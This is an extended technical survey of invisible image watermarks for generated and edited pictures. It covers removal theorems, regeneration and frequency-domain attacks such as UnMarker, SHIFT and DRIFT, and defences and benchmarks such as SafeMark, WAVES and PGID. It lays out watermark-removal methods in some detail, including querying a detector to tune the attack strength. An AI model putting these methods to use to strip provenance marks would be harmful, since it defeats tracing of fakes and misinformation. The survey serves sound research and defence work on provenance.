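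Many of the edits to bedroom and church images replaced most of the scene, for example by turning a bedroom into a bamboo room, and it is debatable whether the photographer's watermark should survive that. The general photographs are a better test of everyday use. Their instructions included changing the light, imitating a painting and adding a butterfly, and about a third of the edits still erased VINE's watermark, even though users making such requests would not have been trying to remove it.

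Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the VINE and TrustMark detectors on images edited with FLUX.1 Kontext, but detection stayed within about five percentage points of its rate before fine-tuning. For TrustMark, increasing the training set from 400 to 3,200 edits made no difference. The detectors memorised the training edits and did little better than chance on new ones.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the edit had destroyed the information. They support this with a theorem that limits what any reader can do. If an edited image retains I bits of information about a random payload of B bits, the chance of getting at least one bit wrong is

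P(error) ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/B

With a 100-bit payload and 20 bits of information left, every possible reader would fail to recover the full payload at least 79 percent of the time. The theorem does not determine how much information FLUX.1 Kontext leaves, and nobody has measured it. Detection also does not require full recovery, and 63 matching bits out of 100 were enough in these tests. The main evidence is therefore the failed retraining, which used only 50 different source images per set. A reader trained on far more images might find information that these readers missed.

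### Editors that keep the mark

Wu and colleagues propose changing the editor instead. Their method, SafeMark, fine-tunes the editor to produce results that look like the original editor's and from which a frozen watermark reader can still read the payload. For FLUX.1 Kontext, they trained a small LoRA add-on that is active only in the last 6 of 28 denoising steps. By then the layout is settled, so the add-on changes only fine details. When it was active in all 28 steps, some requested edits no longer happened.

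With SafeMark, the detector found VINE's mark in every edited test image, and TrustMark's and SleeperMark's in at least 97.8 percent. An editor could get the same result by stamping one payload on every image, so Wu and colleagues ran two checks. After editing, the detector flagged at most 1.1 percent of unmarked images. In images that carried new random payloads, 92 to 99 percent of the bits were still correct. The edited images looked almost the same as before, apart from some softened brush strokes and rain.

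SafeMark works only if whoever runs the editor cooperates, because anyone who runs the unmodified editor can still erase the watermark. A service would also need to know which watermarks to preserve, since Wu and colleagues trained a separate version for each watermark and each set of pictures. SafeMark's outputs inherit VINE's weakness to cropping and rotation. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of ways to trace images through editing and sharing, found no method that works with many generators, is quick to check and survives all the kinds of processing it considered.

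## The proofs that regeneration can remove watermarks

Editing a picture with FLUX.1 Kontext may accidentally erase its watermark, and an attacker can regenerate the picture to erase it deliberately. In 2023 two research groups proved that regenerating a faintly marked image limits how well any detector, existing or future, can find the watermark. A third group argued that no watermark can withstand a persistent attacker.

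### From a defence to an attack

The technique began as a way to protect image classifiers. A change too faint for people to notice can make a classifier name the wrong object. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), Nie, Guo and colleagues proposed removing such changes before classification. Their method, DiffPure, adds a moderate amount of noise to the image and then runs a diffusion model's usual denoising steps from that point. The diffusion model is trained without using the classifier or the attack, so DiffPure can also help against unfamiliar attacks. Blau and others developed a very similar idea at the same time, according to *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023).

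Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise steadily brings the statistics of tampered images closer to those of clean ones. They also derived a limit on how much the restored image can differ from the clean one, and this limit grows with the amount of noise. The noise must therefore be strong enough to remove the tampering without erasing the object that the classifier should recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their method, DiffPure, raised accuracy under attack by up to 7.7 percentage points over earlier defences, though *DiffAttack* (2023) later presented an attack designed to defeat it.

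A faint watermark is also a small change to an image. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same procedure to remove watermarks and proves a stronger result. The proof for DiffPure shows that the difference shrinks, but not how much noise is enough. The newer theorem gives the highest possible detection rate for a given amount of noise.

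### The limit on every detector

The attacker in the theorem has only the marked image, does not know the watermarking scheme and cannot query the detector. The attack converts the image into some representation, which may be the pixels themselves or a latent, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every entry. A model then rebuilds an image from the result. If x is the unmarked image, x_w the marked one and φ the conversion, the distance between the two versions is

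D = ‖φ(x_w) − φ(x)‖

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared differences over all entries.

A diffusion model's noising formula gives the image weight √a and the noise weight √(1 − a), so s, the standard deviation of the noise relative to the image, is √((1 − a)/a). The attack adds no noise and changes nothing when a is 1, and it erases both the watermark and the picture when a is 0.

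The limit comes from the easiest case for the detector, in which it has x, x_w and the key and only has to determine which of the two images the attacker started from. The noise gives each image a distribution of possible results, centred on φ(x) or φ(x_w), with the same spread in every direction. The two distributions differ only along the line between their centres, so only the position along that line helps the detector. Measured in units of s, this position follows a bell curve centred on 0 for the unmarked image and on D/s for the marked one.

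The best possible test is a cut-off on this single number, by a standard result in statistics called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For a given false positive rate (FPR), the cut-off has to be at −Φ⁻¹(FPR), and the marked image exceeds it with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + D/s)

No detector can have a higher true positive rate. (The proof in the paper's appendix divides by s² instead of s, evidently by mistake.)

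At a false positive rate of 1 percent, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. If the noise is as large as the distance, D/s is 1 and the limit is Φ(−1.33), or about 9 percent. If D/s is 3, it is Φ(0.67), or about 75 percent. The limit is much lower at the strict false positive rates that a large platform needs:

| D/s | Highest detection rate at an FPR of 1% | Highest detection rate at an FPR of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
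| 0.5 | 3% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 9% | 0.009% |
| 2 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 75% | 4% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 60% |

Denoising cannot restore the lost information, because the denoiser receives only the noisy representation. Suppose that D/s is 1 and that some denoiser restored the mark well enough for a detector to find it 30 percent of the time. Together, the denoiser and detector would then be a test of the noisy representation that outperforms the best possible test, which is impossible. The same argument applies to any denoiser, including older ones without a neural network, and to any later processing of the image, such as sharpening or upscaling.

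Zhao and colleagues also attacked images with a variational autoencoder, a type of encoder and decoder that adds its own noise. The theorem does not strictly apply to this attack, because the amount of noise depends on the image and could itself reveal the watermark. The attack also worked well in practice.

### What happens to image quality

An attack that ruined the picture would be of little use, so Zhao and colleagues proved a matching guarantee on quality. Suppose that a denoiser, given a noised copy of the unmarked original, returns an image within some distance of that original, and fails to do so with probability δ. Given a noised copy of the marked image instead, it still returns an image within the same distance of the unmarked original, and fails with probability at most

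Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + D/s)

This is the detection limit with δ in place of the false positive rate, though the paper writes it as a minimisation that gives the same value. The limit applies here because, if the denoiser failed much more often on marked images, anyone with the original could use those failures to detect the mark better than the limit allows. With D/s at 1, a failure rate of 1 percent rises to at most 9 percent. With D/s at 3, it could reach 75 percent, so the guarantee is useful only when the noise is strong enough to hide the mark.

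The theorem guarantees only that regeneration will preserve a marked image about as well as it would an unmarked one. If the noise is so strong that the denoiser has to generate faces or lettering from scratch, it will do so in both cases.

### A trade-off for whole collections of images

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, derived a similar limit at about the same time. Instead of one picture and its marked version, they compared the population of all unmarked images with the population of images marked with one key. They measured the gap between these populations by the Wasserstein distance W. This is the average distance one would have to move the images in one population to turn it into the other, using the best possible pairing. After regeneration, every detector must satisfy

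missed marks + false alarms ≥ 1 − erf(W / (2√2 s))

where both errors are rates and erf, the error function, rises from 0 to 1 as W/s grows. If W equals s, the two error rates add up to at least 62 percent. If W is three times s, they add up to at least 13 percent. A provider can lower the detector's threshold to miss fewer marks, but will then flag more unmarked images. Saberi and colleagues call the two errors evasion and spoofing, although spoofing in this formula means an ordinary false positive and not a deliberate forgery.

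At strict false positive rates, the limit of Zhao and colleagues is tighter for the same distance. With a distance equal to s and a false positive rate of 1 percent, their limit allows a detection rate of at most 9 percent, while the formula for populations allows 39 percent. However, W can be smaller than the distance between a picture and its own marked version, because the marked picture may lie closer to some other unmarked picture.

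### How much noise the guarantees require

D adds up over the whole image, so it can be large even when the mark is invisible. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values. A mark that shifts each of them by 1 percent of the brightness range has

D = 0.01 × √196,608 ≈ 4.4

Saberi and colleagues measured an average distance of 4.2 for RivaGAN, a faint post-hoc watermark. To bring D/s down to 1 by adding noise directly to the pixels, an attacker would need noise with a standard deviation more than four times the full brightness range, which would leave little of the original picture.

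The attacks that work in practice use much weaker noise. If RivaGAN's measured distance stands in for W, then at the noise level Saberi and colleagues used in their main test, the formula for populations guarantees only a minimum combined error of well under 1 percent. Yet at that level RivaGAN's AUC fell to 0.62, not far from guessing, so the guarantee explains little of the attack's success. The true value of W may be smaller, which would make the guarantee stronger, but Saberi and colleagues did not calculate it because doing so takes too much computation.

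Another likely explanation is that real detectors are much weaker than the ideal one in the proofs. The ideal detector has the original picture and can add up tiny shifts over every colour value. A real detector has to separate the mark from the picture without the original to compare against. The theorems don't rule out a better detector that finds marks current ones miss after regeneration.

Working in a latent space can also reduce D, because an encoder trained on natural images tends to discard features that look unnatural. Zhao and colleagues found that neural encoders shrank all the existing watermarks they examined. A designer could try to counter this with a faint pattern that the encoder amplifies, much as an adversarial change exploits a classifier. Such a watermark would resist attacks through that encoder but not attacks that add noise directly to the pixels.

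### Marks that change the picture

Neither proof rules out a watermark with a large D. Tree-Ring changes the layout of a picture, and Saberi and colleagues measured an average distance of 118 between its marked and unmarked images, 28 times the distance for RivaGAN. An attacker would need to add so much noise to hide this difference that the model would draw a different picture. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, Tree-Ring's detector still found the mark in nearly every regenerated image.

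Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend moving from invisible marks to ones that keep a picture's meaning but not its exact appearance. They call Tree-Ring "visible" in this sense. A photographer who needs the marked photograph to match the original cannot use such a mark.

A statistically hidden mark can also have a large D, because the proofs are about a detector that has the key. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) points out that the result of Saberi and colleagues requires marked and unmarked images to be close even for a single fixed key. Gaussian Shading and the pseudorandom-code watermark produce images that look like ordinary output to someone without the key, but for any one key they allow only a tiny fraction of all possible sign patterns in the starting noise.

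How the detector reads the mark may also matter. *OptMark* (2025) presents a multi-bit watermark that survives regeneration slightly less well than Gaussian Shading. The paper suggests that this is because OptMark's detector reads the finished image with a neural network instead of inverting the image.

A large D protects a mark only against this proof. An attacker can instead attack the inversion step, as Duong and colleagues showed, or train a substitute detector and change the image until the substitute fails, as Saberi and colleagues did with Tree-Ring. The attacker can also regenerate the image several times. *On the Information-Theoretic Limits of Latent-Space Watermarking Through Pretrained Generators* (2026) models each round as shrinking the signal and adding fresh noise, and calculates how many rounds a payload of a given size can survive. In this model, several rounds do more damage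 than the figure for one round suggests. The calculation assumes Gaussian noise in every round and may not cover the most damaging sequence of attacks.

### A walk through good images

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang and colleagues argue more broadly that strong watermarks are impossible. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality. They measure quality by how well an image fits the prompt, not by how closely it matches the marked image. Someone who asked for a tropical beach may be content with a different beach, as long as it is equally good and unmarked.

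Their attacker has two tools:

- A quality judge scores any image as a response to the prompt.
- A random editor makes small changes, such as repainting a patch, and has at least some fixed chance of preserving the quality each time.

The attacker makes a random edit, keeps it if the judge scores the result at least as high as the original image, and otherwise discards it and tries again. In effect, the attacker takes a random walk through a network whose points are all the sufficiently good images and whose links are single edits that turn one image into another.

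The proof assumes that the walk can get from any good image to any other and does not move in a fixed cycle. After enough steps, the chance of being at a particular image no longer depends on where the walk began. It depends only on the judge and the editor, which the attacker built without the watermark key. The final image is therefore like one made by someone who had never encountered the watermark, and the detector flags it at no more than its false positive rate. A provider cannot prevent this by making most good images count as watermarked, because the detector would then flag a large share of images made by other means.

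In its basic form, the theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about (1 − FPR)/2, or 45 percent for a false positive rate of 10 percent. The rate is halved because Zhang and colleagues assume a connected network only for images of at least median quality. If the assumption also holds for poorer images, the success rate approaches 1 − FPR. The attacker needs more edits if the walk takes longer to become nearly independent of its starting point, or if the judge rejects a larger share of the edits.

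Zhang and colleagues expect more capable models to help attackers more than defenders. In a thought experiment, a user adds an arbitrary mathematical condition to the prompt, chosen so that only one good output satisfies it. The model would then have no freedom to embed a watermark. They noted that models in November 2023 could not follow even simple conditions of this kind.

### Testing the assumptions on pictures

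Zhang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on text, but they also ran a small test on images. Stable Diffusion 2 repainted a random square of the image at each step, and a model trained on people's preferences between images judged the edits. After 100 accepted edits, the average p-value rose from 6 in a million to 0.06 for Stable Signature, and from 18 in a million to 0.21 for a frequency-based mark used with Stable Diffusion. GPT-4 rated the attacked images only slightly worse than the marked ones.

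This is weak evidence for a claim about all watermarks. Both marks were already known to be fragile, and the test did not include Tree-Ring. Zhang and colleagues call the results preliminary because the editor was not much weaker than the models that made the images. Also, repainting with a latent diffusion model often sends the whole picture through an encoder and decoder, and a hundred such passes may have removed the marks regardless of the walk.

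The quality judge is probably the easier assumption to satisfy. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking an output is no harder than producing it, and several models already score images by human preference. But a judge that makes small mistakes at every step can let the image gradually deteriorate. The only detailed test of this problem used text. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) compared automated judges with human raters on 795 edited texts, and the best judge had an F1 score of 77 out of 100. Human reviewers also checked texts from which the attack had removed the watermark and found that about 60 percent had become worse.

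The assumption that the network is connected is harder to defend. Harel-Canada and colleagues suspect that good texts form separate groups, because a story halfway between *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* would probably be bad. Pictures have the same problem, since turning one dog into two by small repaints would produce half-drawn animals along the way, which a competent judge should reject. Larger edits could skip these stages, but a model that can repaint most of a picture well can usually draw a new one from scratch, so an attacker who had one would not need the marked image. The argument therefore matters most when the provider's model is much better than anything the attacker can run.

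Many attackers also want to keep a particular picture. Someone who steals a news photograph, for example, gains little if the walk ends at a different photograph of equal quality. If the judge accepted only images with the same people and setting, the network would contain far fewer images, and possibly none without the mark.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether a text's origin can still be identified after many random edits. They took two texts written for the same prompt, edited one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which original the edited text came from. The models identified the right one in all 4,555 tests, although a few cases required stronger models. The sequences of edits were far too short for the theorem to apply.

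This undermines the proof more than the attack, because a watermark can disappear long before the text becomes untraceable. On average, the edits removed the watermark from 26 percent of texts, or 10 percent after correcting for the quality losses that people noticed. But rewriting sentence by sentence removed one scheme's watermark from 75 percent of texts, or 49 percent after the same correction. Images may behave differently, since a diffusion model can change every part of an image at once.

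### How watermark designers respond

One reply is that these attacks take too long. In the text experiments, one of the editing tools took 213 seconds per step, so 100 steps would take about six hours. This is a good argument against long random walks, but it doesn't work well against regeneration, which takes no longer than generating an ordinary image.

A better reply to the proofs is that regeneration can visibly damage the image. When Saberi and colleagues regenerated RivaGAN images at three increasing noise levels, structural similarity fell from 0.83 to 0.72 and then to 0.63. They warn that the strongest setting may alter images too much for some uses. An attacker who wants a convincing fake of a real event can tolerate less change than one who needs any attractive landscape. Saberi and colleagues conclude that a robust watermark is "challenging, but not necessarily impossible".

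Many designers also aim for something weaker than strong watermarking. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) accepts that a determined attacker can weaken a mark, but argues that marks survive standard editorial work such as recompression and format conversion. That is reasonable for those operations, but the tests with FLUX.1 Kontext suggest that the claim fails once an editor uses AI to change the picture. Zhang and colleagues themselves see uses for weak marks, such as keeping generated images out of training data and making misinformation more expensive to produce.

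*CLUE-MARK* (2024) proves that a watermark that recognises its own images and rejects unmarked ones cannot be both undetectable and perfectly robust. It treats two sets of images as equal in quality if no efficient program without the key can tell them apart. If a mark is undetectable, marked and unmarked images are equal in this sense, so a detector that still found the mark after every change that preserves quality would have to accept unmarked images too. This definition of robustness is so demanding that replacing a picture with an unrelated one can count as a successful attack. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) notes that the random-walk proof does not specify when a mark disappears, and derives an exact level of corruption beyond which robustness is impossible in the setting it studies.

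Designers can still prove security against an attacker who can change the image only by a limited amount. In the scheme from *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, the provider applies a secret transformation to the starting noise, part of which is new for every image. This hides the direction in which a small change would do the most damage. Lee and Chang prove that no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than someone who adds random noise √2 times as strong, even if the attacker has first sent the detector a batch of test images. The result is compatible with the impossibility proofs because it covers only attacks that change the starting noise by a limited amount, and regeneration or a long walk can exceed that limit. Strong enough random noise also removes the mark.

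A detector can also examine many images together. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* puts the mark in an image's meaning and looks for it across several images from one source, such as a social-media profile. The regeneration theorem doesn't rule this out, because its limit applies to a single image. If an attacker regenerates n images independently, each with the same D/s, an ideal detector that combines them has a separation of √n × D/s. At a false positive rate of 1 percent and a D/s of 1, the highest possible detection rate rises from 9 percent for one image to 75 percent for nine.

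## What removal tests and competitions have measured

The regeneration theorem limits how well an ideal detector can perform, but real detectors usually fall well short of that limit. Only experiments can show how much an attacker has to damage a picture to get past them. Early results were hard to compare because each research group chose its own attacks and measure of damage.

### A common benchmark

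*WAVES* (2024), by An, Ding and others, was the first comprehensive benchmark for the robustness of image watermarks, according to Cao and colleagues. It covers three families of attack:

- Distortions are ordinary changes such as compression, blur and cropping.
- Regeneration attacks run once or several times in a row.
- Adversarial attacks compute small changes that mislead the detector, in some cases with the help of a substitute detector that the attacker has trained.

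The WAVES benchmark's main advance was its scoring method. A removal rate means little by itself, because painting the whole picture grey also removes the watermark. WAVES puts several measures of image quality on a common scale, combines them, and plots the result against the detection rate. An attack scores well only if it lowers the detection rate while keeping the picture close to the original.

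WAVES concentrated on Tree-Ring, Stable Signature and StegaStamp, a post-hoc watermark designed to survive printing and rephotographing. Summarising the results in *UnMarker* (2025), Kassis and Hengartner report that regeneration worked against Stable Signature, the most vulnerable of the three to this attack, but weakened Tree-Ring only when it also distorted the picture considerably. They also report that attacks using substitute detectors worked against Tree-Ring but failed against StegaStamp, which was the hardest of the three to remove.

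Kassis and Hengartner regard the attack on Tree-Ring as unrealistic because the attacker needed the provider's autoencoder or images from the same model with different marks. The objection is fair for a closed commercial service, but not for Stable Diffusion, whose autoencoder is public. Iqbal (2026) notes in *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* that repeated regeneration, known as rinsing, could remove even StegaStamp's mark, though with more distortion.

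### Erasing the Invisible

At NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference, a competition called "Erasing the Invisible" invited teams to remove watermarks from images without damaging the images. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) describes its two tracks, each with 300 watermarked images. Contestants knew the watermarking algorithm but not its parameters in the "beige-box" track, and knew nothing about the algorithm in the black-box track.

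The organisers scored image quality and the share of images in which the detector still found the mark, at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. That rate is too loose for a large platform, but it strengthens the evidence of removal, because a detector that misses a mark at a loose limit would also miss it at a strict one. A mark that survives at one in a thousand may still fail at one in a million.

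Knowing the watermarking algorithm helped attackers a great deal. The winning team trained an autoencoder on image pairs it had prepared, to suppress the traces that StegaStamp leaves. The team that placed fifth out of 65 participants overwrote the mark instead. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) reports that overwriting worked on all 150 test images, presumably the StegaStamp half of a track, with a quality penalty of 0.130. If a team that removed every mark finished only fifth, image quality probably decided the top places.

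Contestants could submit their images to the leaderboard up to five times a day and adjust their methods to the score. Many attackers get no such feedback because the detector they face is private.

### UnMarker and the frequencies of an image

Kassis and Hengartner designed the UnMarker attack for the harder situation in which the attacker has one marked image, no access to the detector, no knowledge of the scheme and no data for training a substitute. The attack does not use a diffusion model, so its success does not depend on how well a generator can redraw the image.

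Kassis and Hengartner conclude that a robust watermark must be in the amplitudes of an image's Fourier transform, which represents the image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Pixel values and phases differ too much from one picture to the next to hold a common signal without visible damage, and a mark confined to a small area would not survive cropping. Amplitudes follow much the same curve in every natural image, strong for broad, low-frequency waves and weak for fine, high-frequency ones, so a scheme can shift them slightly in any picture. Kassis and Hengartner expect marks that leave the content unchanged to use mainly high frequencies, and Tree-Ring and StegaStamp to use mainly low ones.

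If so, the attacker does not need to know the pattern. UnMarker looks for an image x′ that differs as much as possible from the marked image x_w in its frequencies while still looking the same:

maximise F(x_w, x′) subject to P(x_w, x′) ≤ t

Here F measures the difference between the two Fourier transforms, P estimates how different the images look to people, and t is the largest visible difference allowed. The attack changes high frequencies by adjusting individual pixels. Low frequencies involve many neighbouring pixels, so the attack changes them by learning a separate blurring filter for each point, filtering most strongly where people are least likely to notice.

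The argument by elimination is weaker for watermarks such as Gaussian Shading. An encrypted pattern of signs leaves the distribution of the starting noise unchanged and can differ for every image, so no fixed set of amplitudes has to carry it. UnMarker's measured results do not depend on the argument. After UnMarker and mild cropping, the highest detection rate among seven schemes was 43 percent.

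Kassis also gave the technology site The Register a figure for Google's SynthID. *UnMarker the AI tool that exposes the fatal flaw in deepfake defense*, an article from the United Nations University, reports that detection fell from 100 percent to about 21 percent. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports only that the attack worked more than half the time across several systems, including Stable Signature.

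A detection rate below 50 percent can be well above chance. UNU calls any such rate worthless because it is no better than chance, but this confuses the detection rate with the accuracy of reading a single bit. Random guessing gets a single bit right 50 percent of the time, whereas a detector that guessed at random with a false positive rate of 1 percent would flag only 1 percent of marked images. If the misses were independent, a provider would catch at least one of five attacked images 94 percent of the time at a detection rate of 43 percent, and 69 percent of the time at a rate of 21 percent. Such rates are far too low for labelling every generated image, but they could still expose an account that posts many of them.

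Much of UnMarker's effect on Tree-Ring came from cropping. Pleimling and colleagues repeated the attack on images from 100 prompts. With a tenth of the picture cropped away, UnMarker left the mark detectable in 18 percent of images, compared with 56 percent after GPT-4o redrew them. Without cropping, GPT-4o removed the mark more effectively than UnMarker. They attribute the benefit of cropping to Tree-Ring spreading its mark unevenly over the image, a weakness that *RingID* had already noted.

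UnMarker is also slow, and reports differ on how well it preserves images. Kassis reports a time of at most two minutes per image on a professional graphics processor. *DeMark* (2026), which presents a rival attack, reports up to five minutes and a noticeable loss of quality. Iqbal needed three to four hours to run the low-frequency attack on 50 images, or about four to five minutes per image.

### Stacking two marks

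One part of the UnMarker attack targets high frequencies and the other targets low ones, so Iqbal proposed that providers defend against it by putting a mark in each range. Iqbal combined HiDDeN, for the high frequencies, with StegaStamp, for the low ones, on 25 photographs of everyday scenes and 25 of faces. The two marks hardly interfered with each other. The ranges in the table cover both orders of embedding and, in the last row, both orders of attack.

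| Attack | HiDDeN bits read correctly | StegaStamp bits read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98–100% | 98–99% |
| High-frequency part only | 60–66% | 96–99% |
| Low-frequency part only | 88–90% | 58–64% |
| Both parts in turn | 57–62% | 59–69% |

Either part alone leaves one mark readable, but using both parts weakens both marks. The results in the last row are close to the readers' scores on unmarked images, which are 58 percent for HiDDeN and 51 percent for StegaStamp. Iqbal set no detection threshold, so the averages do not show how many images a provider would still recognise. The usual false-positive calculation assumes a score of 50 percent on unmarked images, so HiDDeN's 58 percent is a further problem.

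The defence would probably do little to hinder an attacker. UnMarker already includes both a low-frequency and a high-frequency part, and an attacker who does not know the scheme has reason to run both. Iqbal argues that removing two marks requires more visible damage, but almost all of the damage came from the low-frequency part. On LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference on which 0 means identical, that part scored between 0.08 and 0.15 and the high-frequency part about 0.009. Neither HiDDeN nor StegaStamp is built into a diffusion model, and nobody has tested the defence with a starting-noise mark as one of the pair.

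### Regeneration along a random path

*SHIFT* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a regeneration attack that removed between 95 and 100 percent of the marks of nine schemes. Regeneration had earlier seemed weak against starting-noise watermarks because one of them, Tree-Ring, survived it in nearly every image that Zhao and colleagues tested. Bao, Gao and colleagues attribute that result partly to the sampler. Zhao and colleagues restored their noised images with a deterministic sampler, while SHIFT uses one that adds fresh noise as it goes.

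Both kinds of sampler follow the same formula. At each step, the next latent is

√(a_{t−1}) × estimated clean latent + √(1 − a_{t−1} − σ²) × predicted noise + σ × fresh noise

where a_{t−1} is the share of signal at the next noise level. If σ is 0, this is DDIM, and the noised latent completely determines the result. If σ is larger, chance replaces part of the predicted noise at every step. The squares of the three weights still add up to one, so the model goes on producing a natural picture, but it arrives there by a different route each time.

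Random regeneration undermines inversion, which can retrace only a deterministic path. When run on the regenerated picture, inversion estimates the noise that would deterministically produce that picture, and this has little to do with the noise the provider chose. ZoDiac adds a mark by searching for a new starting noise that produces nearly the same picture, whereas random regeneration removes the mark by moving to a starting noise without it. The attacker doesn't need to know whether the mark consists of rings, signs or parity checks, because replacing the noise removes all of them.

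Bao and colleagues measured how much the noise recovered from an image differed from the original noise. In unattacked images, each value differed by 0.34 to 0.69 on average. After SHIFT at its strongest, the average difference was between 1.05 and 1.07 for all nine schemes. Two unrelated arrays of standard Gaussian noise would differ by 2/√π, or about 1.13, because the difference between two independent values has a standard deviation of √2 and therefore an average size of √2 × √(2/π).

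The result is slightly below 1.13. The recovered values may still be weakly correlated with the original noise, or they may be less spread out than true Gaussian noise. The distinction matters for Gaussian Shading because its majority vote can work even when the signs are only slightly more often right than wrong.

### How much the randomness contributes

In *SHIFT*, Bao and colleagues claim to have proved that randomness is essential. Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) withdraw that claim in *DRIFT*, a later version of the attack. Their bound on how close the recovered noise is to unrelated noise holds equally when sampling is deterministic (σ = 0), so it cannot explain any advantage of random sampling. They instead measured the advantage by comparing three deterministic samplers with three random ones on the same images.

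The random samplers needed 32 percent less strength on average than the deterministic ones to halve the detection rate. Strength here means how far along the noising schedule the attack goes. The difference in strength was about a third for Tree-Ring, RingID, Gaussian Shading and the pseudorandom-code watermark, and very small for schemes that fail at the slightest regeneration. The contrast was clearest for Gaussian Shading, whose detection rate fell to 5 percent with random samplers but stayed above that with deterministic ones within the range tested.

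Deterministic samplers reduced Tree-Ring to 5 percent at about one and a half times the strength. The choice of sampler therefore explains only part of why Tree-Ring survived the earlier tests, and the amount of noise probably explains much of the rest.

*DRIFT* also contains a theorem about the noising stage, similar to the regeneration theorem. For a latent of d values with average variance v, the recovered noise can retain at most

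(d/2) × log₂(1 + a v / (1 − a))

bits of information about the original noise, where a is the share of signal left at the end of noising. For the 16,384 values of Stable Diffusion's latent, if v is 1 and signal and noise are equally strong, the limit is 8,192 bits, enough for 32 payloads of 256 bits. To bring the limit down to a single payload, the attacker would have to reduce the image's weight to about 0.15. The theorem thus permits a watermark to survive at strengths where DRIFT removes it in practice, and a better detector might still find something.

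Some schemes are also easier to remove than others. The pseudorandom-code watermark was among the four that SHIFT removed at the lowest strengths, so hiding the mark from everyone without the key did not make it hard to remove. Gaussian Shading was the hardest to remove in *DRIFT*'s comparison. Tree-Ring's ranking is less certain, since it was among the hardest to remove in *SHIFT* but only in the middle in *DRIFT*.

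### What near-total removal costs

At its strong settings, DRIFT removed Tree-Ring's mark from 98 percent of images and the other eight schemes' marks from every image. The quality of the resulting images depends greatly on what the attacker knows. The next table compares three versions of DRIFT with two older attacks that compute a separate change for each image. Pixel error is again a share of the full brightness range.

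| Attack | Marks removed | Pixel error | Structural similarity | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and others | 96.8% | 11% | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Jain and others | 81.3% | 5% | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| DRIFT, one strength for all images | 100% | 19% | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| DRIFT, one strength for each scheme | 96.8% | 7% | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| DRIFT, adjusted to each image and refined | 100% | 6% | 0.71 | 0.15 |

When DRIFT uses the same strength for every image, it changes images more than either older attack, so it would be of little use to an attacker who wants to preserve a particular photograph. The best version submits successive attempts to the detector for a yes-or-no answer, keeps the first one the detector rejects, and then restores detail for as long as the detector still rejects the image. Finding the right strength took only about 2.2 queries per image.

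The fourth row suggests that hiding the detector would not solve the problem. An attacker who knew only which scheme made the mark could remove nearly as many marks with slightly more damage. Bao and colleagues also trained a classifier that identifies the scheme from the recovered noise without any key, and it was right for 99.3 percent of 1,350 images. A secret commercial scheme would be safer, because an attacker could not practise on a public copy to find the right attack strength in advance.

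The classifier's success is consistent with the proof that the pseudorandom-code watermark is undetectable. The proof is about telling marked images from unmarked ones, but the classifier had to choose among nine known schemes and may have identified this one because it found none of the other schemes' patterns.

### Recovering a removed mark

PGID, the May 2026 defence by Duong and colleagues, answers an attack by Müller and others. It can recover marks because the attack makes only faint, computed changes to the image and leaves most of the original latent in place. The detector denoises slightly more than it inverts and steers away from the path that ordinary inversion took through the attacked image.

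This is how much the detector recovered across three lengths of attack when the attacker used the provider's own model:

| Scheme | Images detected after recovery | Payload bits correct after recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 99–100% | No payload |
| Gaussian Shading | 100% | Over 99.7% |
| Pseudorandom code | 97–100% | 96–100% |
| T2SMark | 100% | Over 99.9% |

PGID therefore recovers the user's identity as well as detecting that the image is marked. It needs more denoising than inversion, because with equal amounts the detector recovered almost nothing for Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading. With far too much denoising, PGID itself began to erase the marks.

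The pseudorandom-code watermark was the most fragile. When the attacker used a different version of Stable Diffusion, the share of correct bits fell to 89 percent in one test. A setting that worked against short attacks failed against long ones, so Duong and colleagues suggest running several detectors in parallel with different settings. On PixArt-α, a model with a different architecture, detection stayed at 93 percent or higher for all four schemes, though each was tested on only 30 images.

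PGID also worked against an attack it was not designed for. After an attacker averaged 5,000 marked images and subtracted the shared pattern, PGID raised the share of images in which the detector found Tree-Ring's mark from 10 to 97 percent. It also increased the time needed to check an image from 2.0 to 8.2 seconds, which is acceptable for a disputed picture but not for every upload.

PGID probably does not defend against DRIFT. Duong and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot protect against attacks that do not work by adding a small perturbation, such as rinsing. Random regeneration is another such attack. It replaces the fine structure of the latent with a newly generated one, so the detector has no small perturbation to remove from the original latent.

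### How far the tests resemble real use

The percentages from these tests can't be compared directly because their false positive limits differ too much. The competition allowed one false alarm in a thousand. Duong and colleagues allowed one in a million for three schemes but one in a hundred for Tree-Ring, with a threshold they set using 5,000 unmarked images. *DRIFT* gives no false positive rate for its main results, so it is hard to tell whether a "removed" mark fell just short of the threshold or vanished.

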